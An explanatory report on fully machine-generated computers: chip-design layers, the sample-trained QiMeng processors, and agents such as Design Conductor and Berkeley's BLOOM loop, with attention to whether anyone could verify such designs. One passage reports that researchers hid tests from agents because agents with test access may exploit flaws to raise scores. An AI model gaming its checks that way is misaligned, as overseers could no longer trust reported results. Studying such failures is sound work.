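# Fully machine-generated computers and whether anyone could check them

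## What a computer is made of and which parts people design

A fully machine-generated computer is a hypothetical computer whose hardware and basic software were designed entirely by programs, with no part of the structure chosen by a person. Nobody has built one. But software has done part of chip design since the 1980s, AI systems now write some of what engineers used to write, and a few prominent computer designers expect the process to end in machines that no engineer can understand. Anyone who relied on such a machine would want to know that it computes correctly and has no hidden functions, but would have no designer to ask.

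How much a fully machine-generated computer would change depends on how much anybody understands of an ordinary one now, and that is less than one might suppose. Engineers describe a computer at several levels of detail, from the instructions it executes down to the shapes on the silicon. People write the upper-level descriptions, and programs use them to produce the lower-level ones, which almost nobody looks at.

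### One addition, from program to silicon

Suppose a programmer writes c = a + b, where a is 5 and b is 3. A compiler, the program that translates programmers' text into commands for a processor, turns the line into a RISC-V instruction, something like add x3, x1, x2. This adds the numbers in registers x1 and x2 (small storage slots inside the processor) and puts the sum, 8, in x3. In memory the instruction is 32 bits long: seven bits identify it as arithmetic on registers, ten specify addition, and three groups of five name the registers. RISC-V is an open instruction set, and an instruction set serves as the contract between hardware and software. It lists the commands a processor must obey and their exact effects, but doesn't specify how the processor produces those effects.

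Computers mostly execute such simple commands. Jim Keller, who has led or helped to lead processor projects at AMD, Apple, Tesla and Intel, estimated that six instructions, including add, make up 80% of what a processor core executes (Cutress, 2021, *An AnandTech Interview with Jim Keller*). Before a program's instructions can run, other software has to be in place. Firmware runs first when the power comes on and sets up the hardware. The operating system then loads the program and gives it time on the processor.

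The hardware sits below the instruction set. Architects divide the chip into units, and engineers describe what each unit does in register-transfer-level (RTL) code, which specifies how data moves and changes on each tick of the chip's clock. In Verilog, a common language for RTL, the adder can be a single expression, a + b. The surrounding lines specify which registers supply its inputs and on which tick the result arrives. Writing and verifying RTL takes most of the engineering hours in a chip project, according to *The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026), a guide to electronic design automation (EDA), the software that turns RTL into a finished layout.

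The first large step in that software is logic synthesis. A synthesis program reads the RTL and produces a netlist, which is a list of logic gates and the connections between them. This step turns the plus sign into a circuit. In binary, 5 is 0101 and 3 is 0011, and the circuit adds them column by column from the right, as people do on paper. Each column has three inputs: one bit from each number and a carry from the column before. The sum bit is 1 when an odd number of the inputs are 1, and the carry out is 1 when at least two of them are. For 5 and 3, each of the first three columns gives 0 and carries 1, and the fourth gives 1, so the result is 1000, or eight.

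A circuit that handles one column is a full adder, and chip factories supply it ready-made in a catalogue of standard cells. Sixty-four of them in a row add 64-bit numbers, but in the worst case a carry must pass through all 64 before the answer settles. Other arrangements work out the carries in groups, which takes more gates but is much faster. The engineer who typed the plus sign left this choice to the synthesis program, which Wong and colleagues describe as trying thousands of alternatives to balance speed, area and power. The program's catalogue for a recent manufacturing process holds tens of thousands of cells, many of them the same gate in different sizes and strengths.

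Another set of programs then places each cell on the chip and connects the cells with wires that run through about ten to nineteen layers of metal. These programs produce the layout, a geometric drawing of every layer of the chip, in a file format called GDSII. Sending the layout to the factory is called tape-out, and the factory then takes three or four months to make the chip. On the finished chip, a high voltage stands for 1 and a low voltage for 0, so four wires set to high, low, low, low represent the number eight.

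People once did the lower steps too. Wong and colleagues recount that into the 1970s, through Intel's 8080 processor, engineers sketched layouts on graph paper and technicians cut them into red film with craft knives. The first commercial synthesis program arrived in 1987. AMD's current MI455X accelerator has 320 billion transistors, and no one could draw it by hand or read its netlist in a lifetime.

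### Why software-chosen gates still count as a person's design

Software chose the gates in the adder and decided where they went, but this work is closer to translation than design. The RTL fixes what the circuit must compute on every tick, and the synthesis program may vary only how the circuit computes it. To enforce this, engineers run an equivalence check after synthesis and after each later change to the netlist. The check is a mathematical proof that two descriptions of a circuit give the same output for every input. The cells come from the factory's or a supplier's catalogue, and the fast ways of handling carries come from decades of published work by people. An engineer who wants to know what a cluster of gates is for can usually trace it back to a line of RTL and the person who wrote it.

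The boundary between what people design and what programs generate is not perfectly sharp. Synthesis programs merge gates that serve several functions and move logic from one side of a register to the other, so the netlist does not match the RTL part for part. In this report, "machine-generated" means that a program designed the function as well as the gates, which would be different in kind from synthesis.

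By that standard, machines' share of the design was still modest in 2026 but growing quickly. A Tom's Hardware article from that year, *Silicon is starting to design silicon*, covers the best-known cases, and the table compares them with the usual practice.

| Layer | Who or what usually produces it | Notable reported use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Specification, instruction set, division into units | People | Architect Labs, a chip-design firm, says its system can explore architectures, without details |
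| RTL | People, often at another firm | AI generated all of it for Redwood, Architect Labs' accelerator, by the company's account |
| Netlist | Synthesis software | AI helped to optimise arithmetic circuits in OpenAI's Jalapeño chip |
| Layout | Placement and routing software, within limits that engineers set | Google's AlphaChip places blocks on the company's AI processors |
| Firmware, compiler, operating system | People | AI produced Redwood's firmware and helped with its drivers |

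Redwood goes furthest in automating design, but two human architects wrote its specification. The design had run only on an FPGA, a chip with rewirable logic that engineers use for prototypes, and had not reached tape-out, when a finished design is sent for manufacture. Tom's Hardware concludes that people still define what gets built, which fits every case in the table.

### A weak claim and a strong one

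Talk of computers created entirely by AI conflates two claims. The weaker claim is that programs, not people, wrote every part of the machine, including the RTL and the firmware. Such a computer might be quite ordinary inside, with a textbook adder and textbook registers, and an engineer might find its files easier to follow than a colleague's. Redwood comes close to this, setting aside the specification and the human-designed FPGA it runs on.

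In the strong form, the machine's internal organisation follows no human concept. It would still answer 8 when asked to add 5 and 3, but nobody could point to the part that adds, because nothing in it would correspond to an adder, a register or an instruction. Neither form implies the other, since a chip that people designed could contain one such block. Carter describes a similar problem in scientific discovery in *The Legibility Problem* (2026). He worries that AI systems will express results in concepts that do not map onto ours, so that we could see everything and still not understand it.

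The idea dates back to at least 1995, when Danny Hillis described in *Close to the Singularity* how he had bred programs that put words in alphabetical order. Hillis had co-founded Thinking Machines, which made highly parallel supercomputers. He began with random sequences of instructions, scored each by how well it sorted, kept the best tenth, and made new programs by exchanging pieces between the survivors and adding random changes. After many generations he had a program more efficient than any he could have written, but he could not say how it worked. He had specified what the program should do, but not how. He also claimed that programs of this kind were already helping to make faster computers, which would run the same process faster still.

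Keller, who works in the chip industry, reached a similar conclusion. When Cutress asked in an interview whether an AI model would ever design a chip that human engineers could not understand, Keller said yes, and "it's coming pretty fast". Today, he explained, people can mostly read the RTL or look up the cells and say what they do. But nobody knows why a given number is 0.015843 in a trained neural network, a program made up largely of numbers adjusted by a learning procedure. In his example, if such a network designed a calculator, nobody would understand either the numbers in the network or the circuits it had made. Keller added that what people want from the machine might still come from human experience. These were interview remarks, and he gave no timetable beyond "pretty fast".

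In 2026 the strong form became a stated research goal. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 456*, reported on *Neural Computers*, a paper from Meta and the Saudi university KAUST. Its long-term goal is a learned computer with its computing, memory and interfaces "unified in a single learned runtime substrate rather than engineered as separate modules". The prototypes, which fall far short of this, adapt a video-generating model to draw the screen of a command line or desktop in response to a user's input. They can keep a terminal window looking right, but they handle symbols unreliably. OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy described a similar future in *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* (Karpathy, 2026). Neural networks now run on conventional processors, but he imagined the network as the main machine, using conventional processors for tasks that need exact answers. He presented this as an extrapolation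 and said it would arrive "piece by piece". In either case, the unfamiliar part would at first be the learned numbers, which would still run on ordinary chips.

Apart from predictions by eminent people, the best reason to expect the strong form is that much of a chip's layered structure may exist for the benefit of human teams, and a program that designs the whole chip at once would not need it. Keller told Cutress that a team of more than about a hundred people has to split, with an agreed interface between the halves, because people cannot keep track of more colleagues than that. About 200 people worked on AMD's Zen processor, half on the front end and half on the back end, and the two halves rarely needed to discuss the details behind the interface. Hillis had observed that engineering in general works by dividing a thing into parts and giving each to a different group, and he doubted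 that the brain is so neatly divided.

I think this is right but incomplete, because the boundaries also help people check the design. An equivalence check compares one layer with the next, and a factory can measure a standard cell once and use it a million times. A company that had to show customers that its chip was correct would have good reason to make the design program keep some of the old structure, even if a stranger design ran faster.

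### Unread, unexplained, uncheckable

Opacity, or a lack of human insight into a design, can mean three different things that call for different remedies. Press coverage tends to treat them as one problem, and BGR's headline *AI Designed Computer Chips So Complex That Humans Can't Understand Them* is typical.

A design is unread when nobody has looked at it. The netlist of almost any modern chip is unread, and a good deal of the RTL is unread by the chip's maker. For most chips that combine a processor with other units, Wong and colleagues put the share of RTL that a company writes itself at only 20 to 30%, with the rest reused or licensed from outside. An engineer could read and understand any given part of the netlist, but there is too much to read it all and little reason to try.

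A design is unexplained when people have examined it and still cannot say why it works. Hillis's sorting programs are the clearest example. In *Recreating evolution inside a computer*, a 2016 Web of Stories interview, he said he could see every line of code but could not explain why that sequence of instructions should sort numbers perfectly.

A design is uncheckable when no available test or proof settles whether it meets its specification, the statement of what it must do. Engineers have three main ways to check a chip. Simulation runs the design as software on chosen inputs and compares the results with those of a reference model, a program the engineers trust to be correct. Formal verification is a mathematical proof, checked by software, that the design has a stated property for every possible input. Manufacturing tests apply signals to each finished chip to find factory defects, so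 they cannot show that the design itself is right.

The 64-bit adder has 2<sup>128</sup> possible pairs of inputs, and a simulator that tried a billion pairs a second would need about 10<sup>22</sup> years to test them all. A proof tool can quickly establish whether the adder is correct for every input, because the circuit is small and regular. However, Wong and colleagues report that proof tools reach the limit of their capacity on larger blocks that do heavy arithmetic on wide numbers. Unless someone finds a way to divide such a block into provable pieces, engineers can only test a sample of its inputs and won't know whether it is correct for all of them. This can be true even if people wrote every line of the block and can explain all of it.

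A program can sometimes be fully checked even if nobody understands it. Hillis said he knew his program worked because he had tested it, and for one common kind of sorting program, testing can be conclusive. If the program is a fixed list of steps that each compare two items and swap them when they are out of order, a theorem called the zero-one principle guarantees that it sorts every input as long as it sorts every sequence of zeros and ones. For sixteen items, that requires 65,536 tests, which a computer finishes in well under a second. Hillis went much further and compared an evolved program that flies an airliner to a human pilot, whom passengers trust even though a pilot's workings are equally obscure. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because passengers have a century of experience with how pilots fail, and no theorem reduces flying to a small set of cases that can all be tested.

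## Generating a processor from examples of its behaviour

Hillis specified what his sorting programs should achieve and left the method to selection. Cheng, Jin and colleagues (2023) at the Chinese Academy of Sciences later generated most of a working processor core in a comparable way. In *Pushing the Limits of Machine Design*, they gave a program examples of correct processor behaviour, but no RTL and no description of an adder or any other part, and it built logic that reproduced the examples. A factory then made the chip. The chip offers a rare chance to see, in real hardware, whether a machine-generated design departs from human concepts and how far anyone can trust it.

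### The processor as one function

The method treats the whole core as a single Boolean function, a rule that turns one string of bits into another. Each example pairs an input string with the correct output string. The input holds everything that determines what happens on the next clock tick: the instruction, any incoming data, the contents of the registers, and the program counter, which holds the address of the current instruction. The output holds what all of these should be afterwards. For `add x3, x1, x2`, with 5 in x1 and 3 in x2, the correct output has 8 in x3, the other registers unchanged, and the program counter moved on to the next instruction.

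Cheng and colleagues' processor has 1,798 input bits and 1,826 output bits. A full table of its function would need 2<sup>1798</sup> rows, a number with 542 digits. *Automated CPU Design by Learning from Input-Output Examples* (2024), the peer-reviewed version by Cheng, Jin and colleagues, puts the number of training examples at fewer than 2<sup>40</sup> (about a trillion). The program had to infer the rest of the table from those examples.

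They also estimate that there are 10<sup>10<sup>540</sup></sup> possible functions of this size, and call this the largest search space of any machine-designed object. The number is a poor measure of difficulty, because there are also more than 10<sup>10<sup>39</sup></sup> possible functions with the inputs and outputs of a 64-bit adder, and a synthesis program can produce the right one from a plus sign in the source code.

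### Split, guess and merge

A binary decision diagram is a flowchart for a Boolean function. Each node tests one input bit and leads to one node if the bit is 0 and to another if it is 1, until the path ends at a 0 or a 1, which is the output. Software normally builds such diagrams from a formula or RTL. Cheng and colleagues had neither, so they devised the Binary Speculation Diagram (BSD), in which a guessed constant replaces each branch the program has not yet explored.

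The diagram for each output bit starts as a single guess. The program then picks an input bit x and splits the function F in two, using a rule that goes back to George Boole:

F = (not x and F<sub>0</sub>) or (x and F<sub>1</sub>)

F<sub>0</sub> is the function with x set to 0, and F<sub>1</sub> is the function with x set to 1. For each half, the program draws random values for the other bits and looks up the correct outputs. If the outputs are all the same, the program replaces that half with that constant value. If they are mixed, it uses the more common value as a provisional guess and splits the half again in a later round. A split cannot make the diagram less accurate, because each half could keep the old guess.

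Splitting alone would soon fail, since every round can double the number of branches. So the program also compares branches, and when two give the same output on every sampled input (up to a million samples per node), it merges them and builds the rest only once. Because the order of the bits also matters, the program splits in each round on the bit that most improves the measured accuracy, and it uses the same order for output bits whose circuits have a lot in common.

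To find those output bits, Cheng and colleagues define the "Boolean distance" between two functions as the size of a circuit for one plus the size of a circuit for the other, minus the size of a circuit that computes both. Despite the name, a large distance means the two functions can share a lot of logic. In an 8-bit adder, the top two output bits need circuits of size 23 and 43 separately but only 46 together, so their distance is 20 and the program groups them. The finished adder has 139 nodes, compared with about 65,536 with random ordering and no grouping or merging.

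When the diagram is complete, the program runs the design on validation tests. If a test fails, the program samples more examples and extends the diagram, repeating this until the design passes.

### A carry bit by hand

The carry output of a full adder is simple enough to work through on paper. It depends on three inputs, a, b and c. It is 1 when at least two of them are 1, which happens in four of the eight possible cases.

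| Step | Guess for each branch | Inputs answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 for everything | 4 of 8 |
| Split on a | 0 if a is 0; 1 if a is 1 | 6 of 8 |
| Split both halves on b | 0 if a and b are both 0; 1 if both are 1; 0 if they differ | 6 of 8 |
| Merge the two branches where a and b differ, then split on c | As before if a and b are equal; otherwise 0 if c is 0 and 1 if c is 1 | 8 of 8 |

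The split on b gains no accuracy, but it separates the cases that a and b already settle from the two that still depend on c. Those two give identical outputs, so the program merges them and tests c once for both. The diagram has four tests, where a full tree would have seven. It also matches the textbook rule for carries: if the two bits are equal, the carry out is that bit, and otherwise it is the incoming carry.

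Someone working on paper can see all eight rows of the truth table, but the program uses only the rows it happens to draw. In the half where a is 0, the carry is 1 only if b and c are both 1. Ten random draws from that half would all miss this case about 6% of the time, since (3/4)<sup>10</sup> is about 0.056. The program would then set the carry to 0 for the whole half, and the circuit would give the wrong carry whenever a is 0 and b and c are both 1.

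### A chip that boots Linux

The program generated the core in under five hours on a cluster of 68 servers. Cheng and colleagues converted the diagram into Verilog node by node and ran it through commercial synthesis and layout tools. They tested the netlist on FPGAs and sent the design to the factory in December 2021. The chip, which they named Enlightenment-1 and later QiMeng-CPU-v1, runs at 300 MHz. It boots Linux and runs programs from a standard benchmark suite. On Dhrystone, a small speed test, it roughly matches Intel's 80486SX of 1991.

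That is a striking result for logic that nobody wrote, but the design is wasteful. The core has 4,272,680 gates, about fourteen times the 300,000 or so that Cheng and colleagues attribute to the Intel 80486. One part of the diagram, for a single output bit, has 33,224 gates, whereas an adder that Nvidia researchers generated by another method has 118. The core also has no instructions for multiplication or division, because the version of RISC-V it implements omits them. A method based on decision diagrams would struggle to add a multiplier, because such diagrams are known to grow exponentially for multiplication, whatever the order of the bits.

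Cheng and colleagues contrast the five hours with about 5,000 hours of human work on an equivalent processor, and conclude that the design cycle shrank a thousandfold. But this compares running time on 68 servers with human labour, and the five hours cover only the logic of the core, leaving out the layout and the rest of the chip.

### What agreement on random samples guarantees

If a generated circuit is wrong on a fraction p of all inputs, one random input fails to expose this with probability 1 − p, and n independent ones all fail with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, which is at most e<sup>−pn</sup>. When p is 3/n, this limit is e<sup>−3</sup>, or just under 5%. So if the circuit matches the reference model on n random inputs, one can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3/n. The bound doesn't depend on the circuit's size, which makes sampling attractive for a function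 whose truth table has a 542-digit number of rows.

A million samples at a node can therefore show, at best, that the error rate there is below three in a million, and a trillion samples can show that it is below about 3 × 10<sup>−12</sup>. Cheng and colleagues claim an accuracy above 99.99999999999%, or less than one error in 10<sup>13</sup>, a standard they take from the number of instructions Intel ran when it validated the Pentium 4. Establishing that accuracy with 95% confidence would take 3 × 10<sup>13</sup> random samples without a mismatch, more than 25 times the size of the training set. The standard is also less strict than it looks, because a 300 MHz processor that completed one instruction per tick and erred once in 10<sup>13</sup> instructions would make a mistake about every nine hours.

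The papers also contain a theorem on merging, but it adds no assurance at the settings used. After T merges, each based on K samples, the probability that the error rate exceeds δ is at most T/(Kδ). With a million samples and δ at 10<sup>−13</sup>, the bound for a single merge is ten million, and an upper bound on a probability is useless above 1. The error may still be tiny, because a bad merge deep in the diagram affects only the inputs that reach it. But the evidence for that comes from testing, since the theorem guarantees only that errors vanish as the number of samples grows without limit.

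A more serious weakness is that an error rate is an average over inputs. A processor could work perfectly except when two of its 32-bit registers, 64 bits in all, hold one particular pair of values. On random inputs, it would give a wrong answer at a rate of 2<sup>−64</sup>, or about 5 × 10<sup>−20</sup>, which is nearly two million times lower than the claimed accuracy allows. Someone who had planted the flaw could trigger it on the first try, but a tester using random inputs would need 5.5 × 10<sup>19</sup> samples for a 95% chance of finding it. At a billion samples per second, that would take about 1,750 years.

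Rare inputs can cause trouble even if no one has planted anything, because ordinary instructions depend on them. RISC-V has an instruction that jumps to another part of the program if two registers hold equal values. Two random 32-bit values are equal about once in 4.3 billion draws, so a million random samples would almost certainly include no jumps, and the program generating the processor would fix the output at "never jump". The resulting processor would be right on more than 99.9999999% of random comparisons but unable to run most software.

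Cheng and colleagues supplemented random inputs with examples from existing programs and test cases, where equal values are common, which is presumably why their chip handles such instructions correctly. With these examples included, the 3/n rule no longer applies, because real programs are not independent random draws. The examples include a rare case only if existing software or test suites already contained it, so the chip could still handle an untested rare case incorrectly.

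A proof could close the gap. The 2024 paper notes that each part of a BSD is an explicit logical formula, which a SAT solver, a program that determines whether any input can make a formula true, can check. But the method lacks a formal description of the right answer. Cheng and colleagues had one candidate, the human-designed processor from their comparison of design times, whose registers behave identically to those of the generated processor. An equivalence check between the two, if it finished, would cover every input, including the 64-bit pair above. However, people would have to design the processor first, which is the work the method was meant to save.

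### What people supplied, and the von Neumann claim

People had designed all the behaviour that the program reproduced. They wrote the RISC-V instruction set, the legacy programs and the test cases, and the correct outputs for random inputs came from a simulator or processor that already implemented the instruction set. Cheng and colleagues determined the processor's registers and their widths when they listed the input and output bits. They also chose the limits on sampling and on the width of the diagram. Commercial tools with a catalogue of standard cells did the rest of the conversion to silicon. The method did not generate the clock generator, the Ethernet controller or the memory-card controller on the same chip.

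The generated logic between the registers still fills about 96% of the core's area. Unlike synthesis output, this logic has no human-written RTL behind it, although it copies an existing function.

This matters for the boldest claim in both papers, that the method discovered the von Neumann architecture from scratch. In a von Neumann machine, the program sits in memory alongside the data, and a control unit reads its instructions and directs an arithmetic unit. Cheng and colleagues report that the upper layers of their diagram act as a control unit and the lower layers contain an arithmetic unit. A labelled figure shows these divided further into an instruction decoder, a unit for loading and storing data, and other familiar parts.

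The evidence supports a much smaller claim. The inputs included an instruction and a program counter, so the idea of a stored program was already in the data, and the memory was not part of the generated circuit. It is also unsurprising that control came first. Some bits of a RISC-V instruction determine whether the processor should add, compare or load, and those bits affect the outputs more than almost any others. A program that always splits on the most informative bit will tend to test them early, much as splitting this way in the carry example produced a textbook rule that had not been supplied.

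Another experiment by Cheng and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Pipelining, a standard technique, speeds up a processor by dividing the work on each instruction into stages, so that one instruction can start before the last has finished. To obtain a two-stage pipeline, they had to add examples derived from the internal state of a processor that already had one. The resulting core ran at 600 MHz. They acknowledge that they have not yet generated such structures without this prior knowledge.

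Even so, if engineers can point to a region of the labelled diagram that decodes instructions, the core is not completely unexplained. They can also read any single path through the diagram as a list of conditions, which the 2024 paper presents as a way to locate faulty logic. But a list of conditions on dozens of bits describes what the circuit does in only one case. Explaining why the outputs add up to a correct sum would take a more general account, like the textbook rule for carries. In any case, engineers will leave most of the core's four million gates unread.

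### QiMeng-CPU-v2 and the QiMeng system

The original method could generate only processors that finish one instruction before starting the next. Most modern processors are superscalar, meaning they can execute several instructions on the same tick. This is hard when one instruction needs the result of another. If `add x3, x1, x2` is followed by an instruction that uses `x3`, the second instruction has to wait unless the hardware can predict what `x3` will be.

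In *QiMeng-CPU-v2*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generate the predictors. They start from a finished single-cycle processor, of the kind the earlier method can produce, and add a small memory of past values next to the units that execute instructions. Simulated annealing, a search procedure, selects which values to keep. It makes small random changes to the selection and usually rejects those that make the stored values less useful. A BSD then learns either to predict the needed data from the stored values or to make no prediction.

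An abstention delays the program by one tick, but a wrong prediction would corrupt its results. Cheng and colleagues therefore train the predictor until it makes no errors, then check it formally with an SMT solver, a relative of the SAT solver that also handles numbers. If the check fails, they train on more examples. The proof is better than sampling because it covers every input to the predictor. It does not cover the processor underneath, so a rare mistake in the original core would carry over into the new one.

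People also supplied more of the structure this time. Cheng and colleagues followed existing practice and chose to use three predictors, one each for memory, the program counter and the general registers. The resulting processor has about 17 million gates and four arithmetic units. It ran Linux and other programs on an FPGA, and a chip was in preparation when the paper came out. Its predictors cover about 70% of dependent data, compared with 75% for human-designed ones in the same architecture.

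The headline result, a 380-fold speed-up over the earlier chip, comes from simulation. It would put the new processor level with the Arm Cortex-A53, a common phone processor of the 2010s. Four arithmetic units can at most quadruple the number of instructions per tick, so most of the gain must come from elsewhere, and the paper's breakdown suggests the memory predictor. The simulated score is about 4 million Dhrystone runs per second with the predictor and about 16,000, the same as the earlier chip, without it. On the FPGA, the processor took an average of 2.3 ticks per instruction, although a superscalar design is meant to complete more than one instruction per tick.

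Another follow-up moved further from human practice. Engineers usually divide a pipeline between large functional units, but the Institute of Computing Technology's *Breakthroughs in the State Key Laboratory of Processors* (2024) describes a program that analyses dependencies between individual gates and places the divisions there. Performance rose by an average factor of 1.57, and in some cases the pipelines beat human designs. A division that cuts through an adder would be hard to match to any unit engineers recognise, so this small project comes closer to producing unfamiliar hardware than the processor labelled von Neumann did.

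Zhang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *QiMeng*, describe both processors as part of a much larger plan. They would train a language model on chip design and build two agents on top of it, one for hardware and one for software. The group would first build separate applications and use them to generate training data, then rebuild the agents around the trained model, and finally run the whole system in a self-improving loop. In 2025 they were still building the applications. In *China claims to have developed the world's first AI-designed processor*, Tom's Hardware credited a language model with the processors' architecture, but Zhang and colleagues state that neither processor used their model.

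The group plans to combine the two approaches. A language model would write Verilog from a prose specification, and software would convert each module into a BSD, compare it with sampled examples and split the faulty nodes until the errors disappeared. Language models' code needs this correction, as the group's best Verilog model solved 68.6% of the problems on one benchmark at the first attempt. But the repairs would be only as reliable as the samples, and they could leave a module that began as readable code full of automatically generated patches.

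Later work has mostly extended these two lines separately. *Data-Driven Automated Processor Design* (Guan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reviews the BSD methods and presents the same two processors as their main results. Papers under the QiMeng name have concentrated on language models that write Verilog. *QiMeng-CRUX* (2025) shows how much the wording of the request matters. A model asked to design a circuit that detects the sequence 101 succeeded in all 20 attempts when the description listed what the circuit should do in every state, but in 12 of 20 when the description stated only the goal, as an engineer would. Other groups have gone straight from prose to a complete processor. In *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026), for example, an agent started from a requirements document of 219 words.

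## AI agents that turn a written specification into a chip layout

Design Conductor's requirements document is only 219 words long, but it settles much of the design. Krishna and colleagues, who work at the chip-design company Verkor, asked for a RISC-V core called VerCore with a five-stage pipeline that starts at most one instruction per clock tick, in program order. They also specified its instructions, its connections to the caches (small, fast memories next to the core), a target clock rate of 1.6 GHz and an average of at most 1.5 ticks per instruction. They wanted the highest possible score on CoreMark, a small speed test, within these limits.

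These agents are programs in which language models read files, write code and run other software over many steps, using the result of each step in the next. Design Conductor also had the RISC-V manuals, a compiler, and a RISC-V simulator called Spike as its reference model. The company says the agent worked without help for 12 hours in December 2025 and produced a complete layout.

### From the requirements to a layout

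The agent started by writing a design proposal, mostly in English, that listed what each stage would do. The five stages fetch an instruction, decode it and read its registers, execute it, access memory if necessary, and write the result back. When `add x3, x1, x2` reaches the third stage, the adder adds 5 and 3 to get 8, but the 8 is written to `x3` only two stages later. If the next instruction used `x3`, it would read the old value. The proposal therefore included forwarding, extra wiring that carries a result directly from a later stage to the instruction that needs it.

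The next step was a review, before any RTL was written. For the multiplier, a second model session traced seven situations tick by tick, such as a multiplication followed by an instruction that needs the product. It approved the design but raised two major concerns and three minor ones. The agent then wrote Verilog for each module, along with a testbench, a program that feeds inputs to the module and checks its outputs. It fixed each module until it passed.

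Once the modules worked separately, the agent joined them and ran the same programs on the simulated core and on Spike, comparing every register write and memory access. In one early mismatch, the third write should have put 0x3224 in register `x2`, as it did on Spike, but the simulated core put 0x300c in `x5` (the numbers are in base 16). The agent converted the recording of the core's signals into a table, searched it with a short Python script it wrote, and found that the program had jumped from address 0x2008 to 0x2020. A pipelined processor has already fetched the next instruction by the time it executes a jump, and must discard it. VerCore had failed to discard it, so the instruction at 0x200c had run and written its result. In its report, the agent identified the faulty logic and proposed a repair.

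After the test programs passed, the agent worked on the chip's speed. A chip's clock speed is limited by its critical path, the slowest chain of gates that a signal must get through in one tick. At 1.6 GHz, a tick lasts 625 picoseconds. According to the requirements, data from the caches would arrive 70% of the way through the tick, so any logic that used the data in the same tick had less than 190 picoseconds to finish. The agent ran the layout tools, read their timing reports, changed the RTL and ran the tools again.

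Some of these changes involved a trade-off. If the core decides in the second stage whether to jump, it wastes one tick per jump, and if it decides in the third, it wastes two. Suppose one instruction in six is a jump and nothing else causes delay. The early decision then averages 1.17 ticks per instruction and the late one 1.33, so the late version would need a clock about 14% faster to keep up. But the early decision requires a comparison right after forwarding, which lengthens the critical path. The agent took versions of both kinds through to layout and found that the early decision was fast enough. Krishna and colleagues observe that the agent had rediscovered the critical path of the original five-stage MIPS processor from the 1980s.

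The core runs at 1.48 GHz, short of the 1.6 GHz target, and scores 3,261 on CoreMark, a score that Krishna and colleagues compare to that of a low-end Intel laptop processor from 2011. Both numbers come from software, not a physical chip. The layout leaves out the caches. It also uses ASAP7, an academic model of a 7-nanometre process that no factory runs, so "tape-out ready" means only that the files are complete. The paper's title calls the core Linux-capable, but the tests named in the paper are programs such as CoreMark and MD5, and the requirements include none of the privileged modes that Linux needs. The generated Chinese core in the previous section was much slower and more wasteful, but it was manufactured and booted Linux.

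VerCore is far easier to understand than that core. It has a recognisable adder, registers and pipeline, its multiplier follows a textbook scheme, and the agent left design documents and debugging reports in English. Krishna and colleagues promised to publish the RTL and the scripts that rebuild the layout, which would let outsiders check the result. They kept most of the agent's software secret, so outsiders could not use those files to check the claim that the agent worked alone.

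### Why targets have to be measurable

Design Conductor made some basic mistakes. It sometimes treated Verilog as if it were ordinary software, in which lines run one after another, and once concluded that fewer dependent lines of code would shorten the critical path. But Verilog describes circuits that all operate at the same time, and delay depends on the gates each line produces. The one-line expression a + b can require a carry to pass through 64 adders, which may take much longer than ten lines of simple logic. The agent also built forwarding circuits that were too slow, and when the core missed its timing target, it tried to add pipeline stages before it looked for a simpler cause. These errors slowed the work but did little lasting harm, because they showed up in the timing reports.

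An error that no tool measures is more serious. When Krishna and colleagues left the limit of 1.5 ticks per instruction out of the specification, the agent sometimes produced a core that handled jumps and forwarding much less efficiently. Such a core still computes the right answers and would match Spike on every register write. When the specification included the limit, the agent added a tick counter to its testbench and worked until the core met the limit. Krishna and colleagues concluded that a specification must be tight and measurable, and that experienced architects would still have to guide the agent.

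Cui, Hermida-Rivera and colleagues at Berkeley (2026) came to a similar view, starting instead from a mature processor. In *From Seed to BLOOM*, they used agents based on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol to improve BOOM, an open RISC-V core that researchers had developed for more than a decade. BOOM is much more complicated than VerCore because it executes instructions out of order, as their data becomes ready. In less than a month, the agents produced a version that completes 85% more instructions per clock cycle and has a 27% faster clock. It runs a standard set of programs 2.34 times as fast as the original but takes up 33% more area.

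The agents ran without people, but Cui and colleagues spent many months designing the loop around them. In the first version, agents looked for the processor's worst bottlenecks, which hardly changed between rounds, so the agents ignored most of the core. The team rewrote the loop to send agents to eleven parts of the processor in turn. When progress on instructions per tick stalled, they changed the goal to running time. They also put the correctness and speed tests where the agents could not see or change them, because an agent with access to its tests may raise its score by exploiting their flaws.

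The evidence that the new core works is unusually extensive. Cui and colleagues ran the full benchmark suite, more than 30 trillion instructions, on an FPGA-based simulator and checked that the core functioned correctly. The number of instructions is about the same as the number of random samples needed to support the accuracy that Cheng and colleagues claimed for their core. As with that core, though, the test programs could miss a rare case.

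### Shorter instructions and weaker checks

Verkor's next system was meant to need less direction. In *Design Conductor 2.0*, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) claim that it can start from a concept and write its own specification. Their main example is VerTQ, an accelerator for TurboQuant. TurboQuant is a Google method for compressing the data a language model stores about earlier text while generating the next word. The agent received a page of instructions, the TurboQuant paper and existing TurboQuant software, and worked for about 80 hours.

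Krishna and colleagues specified that the block should sit in front of memory and run at 125 MHz on a particular FPGA, but left most of its structure to the agent. The agent's design contains 5,129 floating-point units in a pipeline 240 clock cycles long. Because the FPGA consists of four pieces of silicon with slow connections between them, the agent fitted the design into three and kept the number of crossings between pieces low.

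The new example, VerTQ, partly answers an objection to the first. Some in the industry suspected that the language models had seen RISC-V cores in training, because many open ones are available online. Krishna and colleagues call this objection specious. They also knew of no existing hardware for TurboQuant that a model could have copied. But the instructions postponed connecting a real FPGA, and the reported results for VerTQ are a layout and simulations.

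VerTQ was also harder to check than VerCore. If Spike writes 8 to `x3` and VerCore writes anything else, something is wrong. VerTQ does much of its arithmetic with 16-bit numbers to save space, so its results differ slightly from the reference software even when the design is right. Each difference could be harmless rounding or a bug, and the agent had to trace it to find out which.

At least one was a bug. VerTQ has a circuit that computes exponentials with a polynomial, and its error was too large in some cases, so the agent switched to a fifth-degree polynomial. For e<sup>−0.693</sup>, which is about 0.5, the standard third-degree polynomial gives 0.492 and the fifth-degree one gives 0.4999. In a small test, an error as large as the third-degree polynomial's might pass for ordinary rounding. The full-system test covered all 36 layers of a language model, but it was small because it used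 a context of only 64 tokens, or pieces of text. Krishna and colleagues would have liked to try 32,000.

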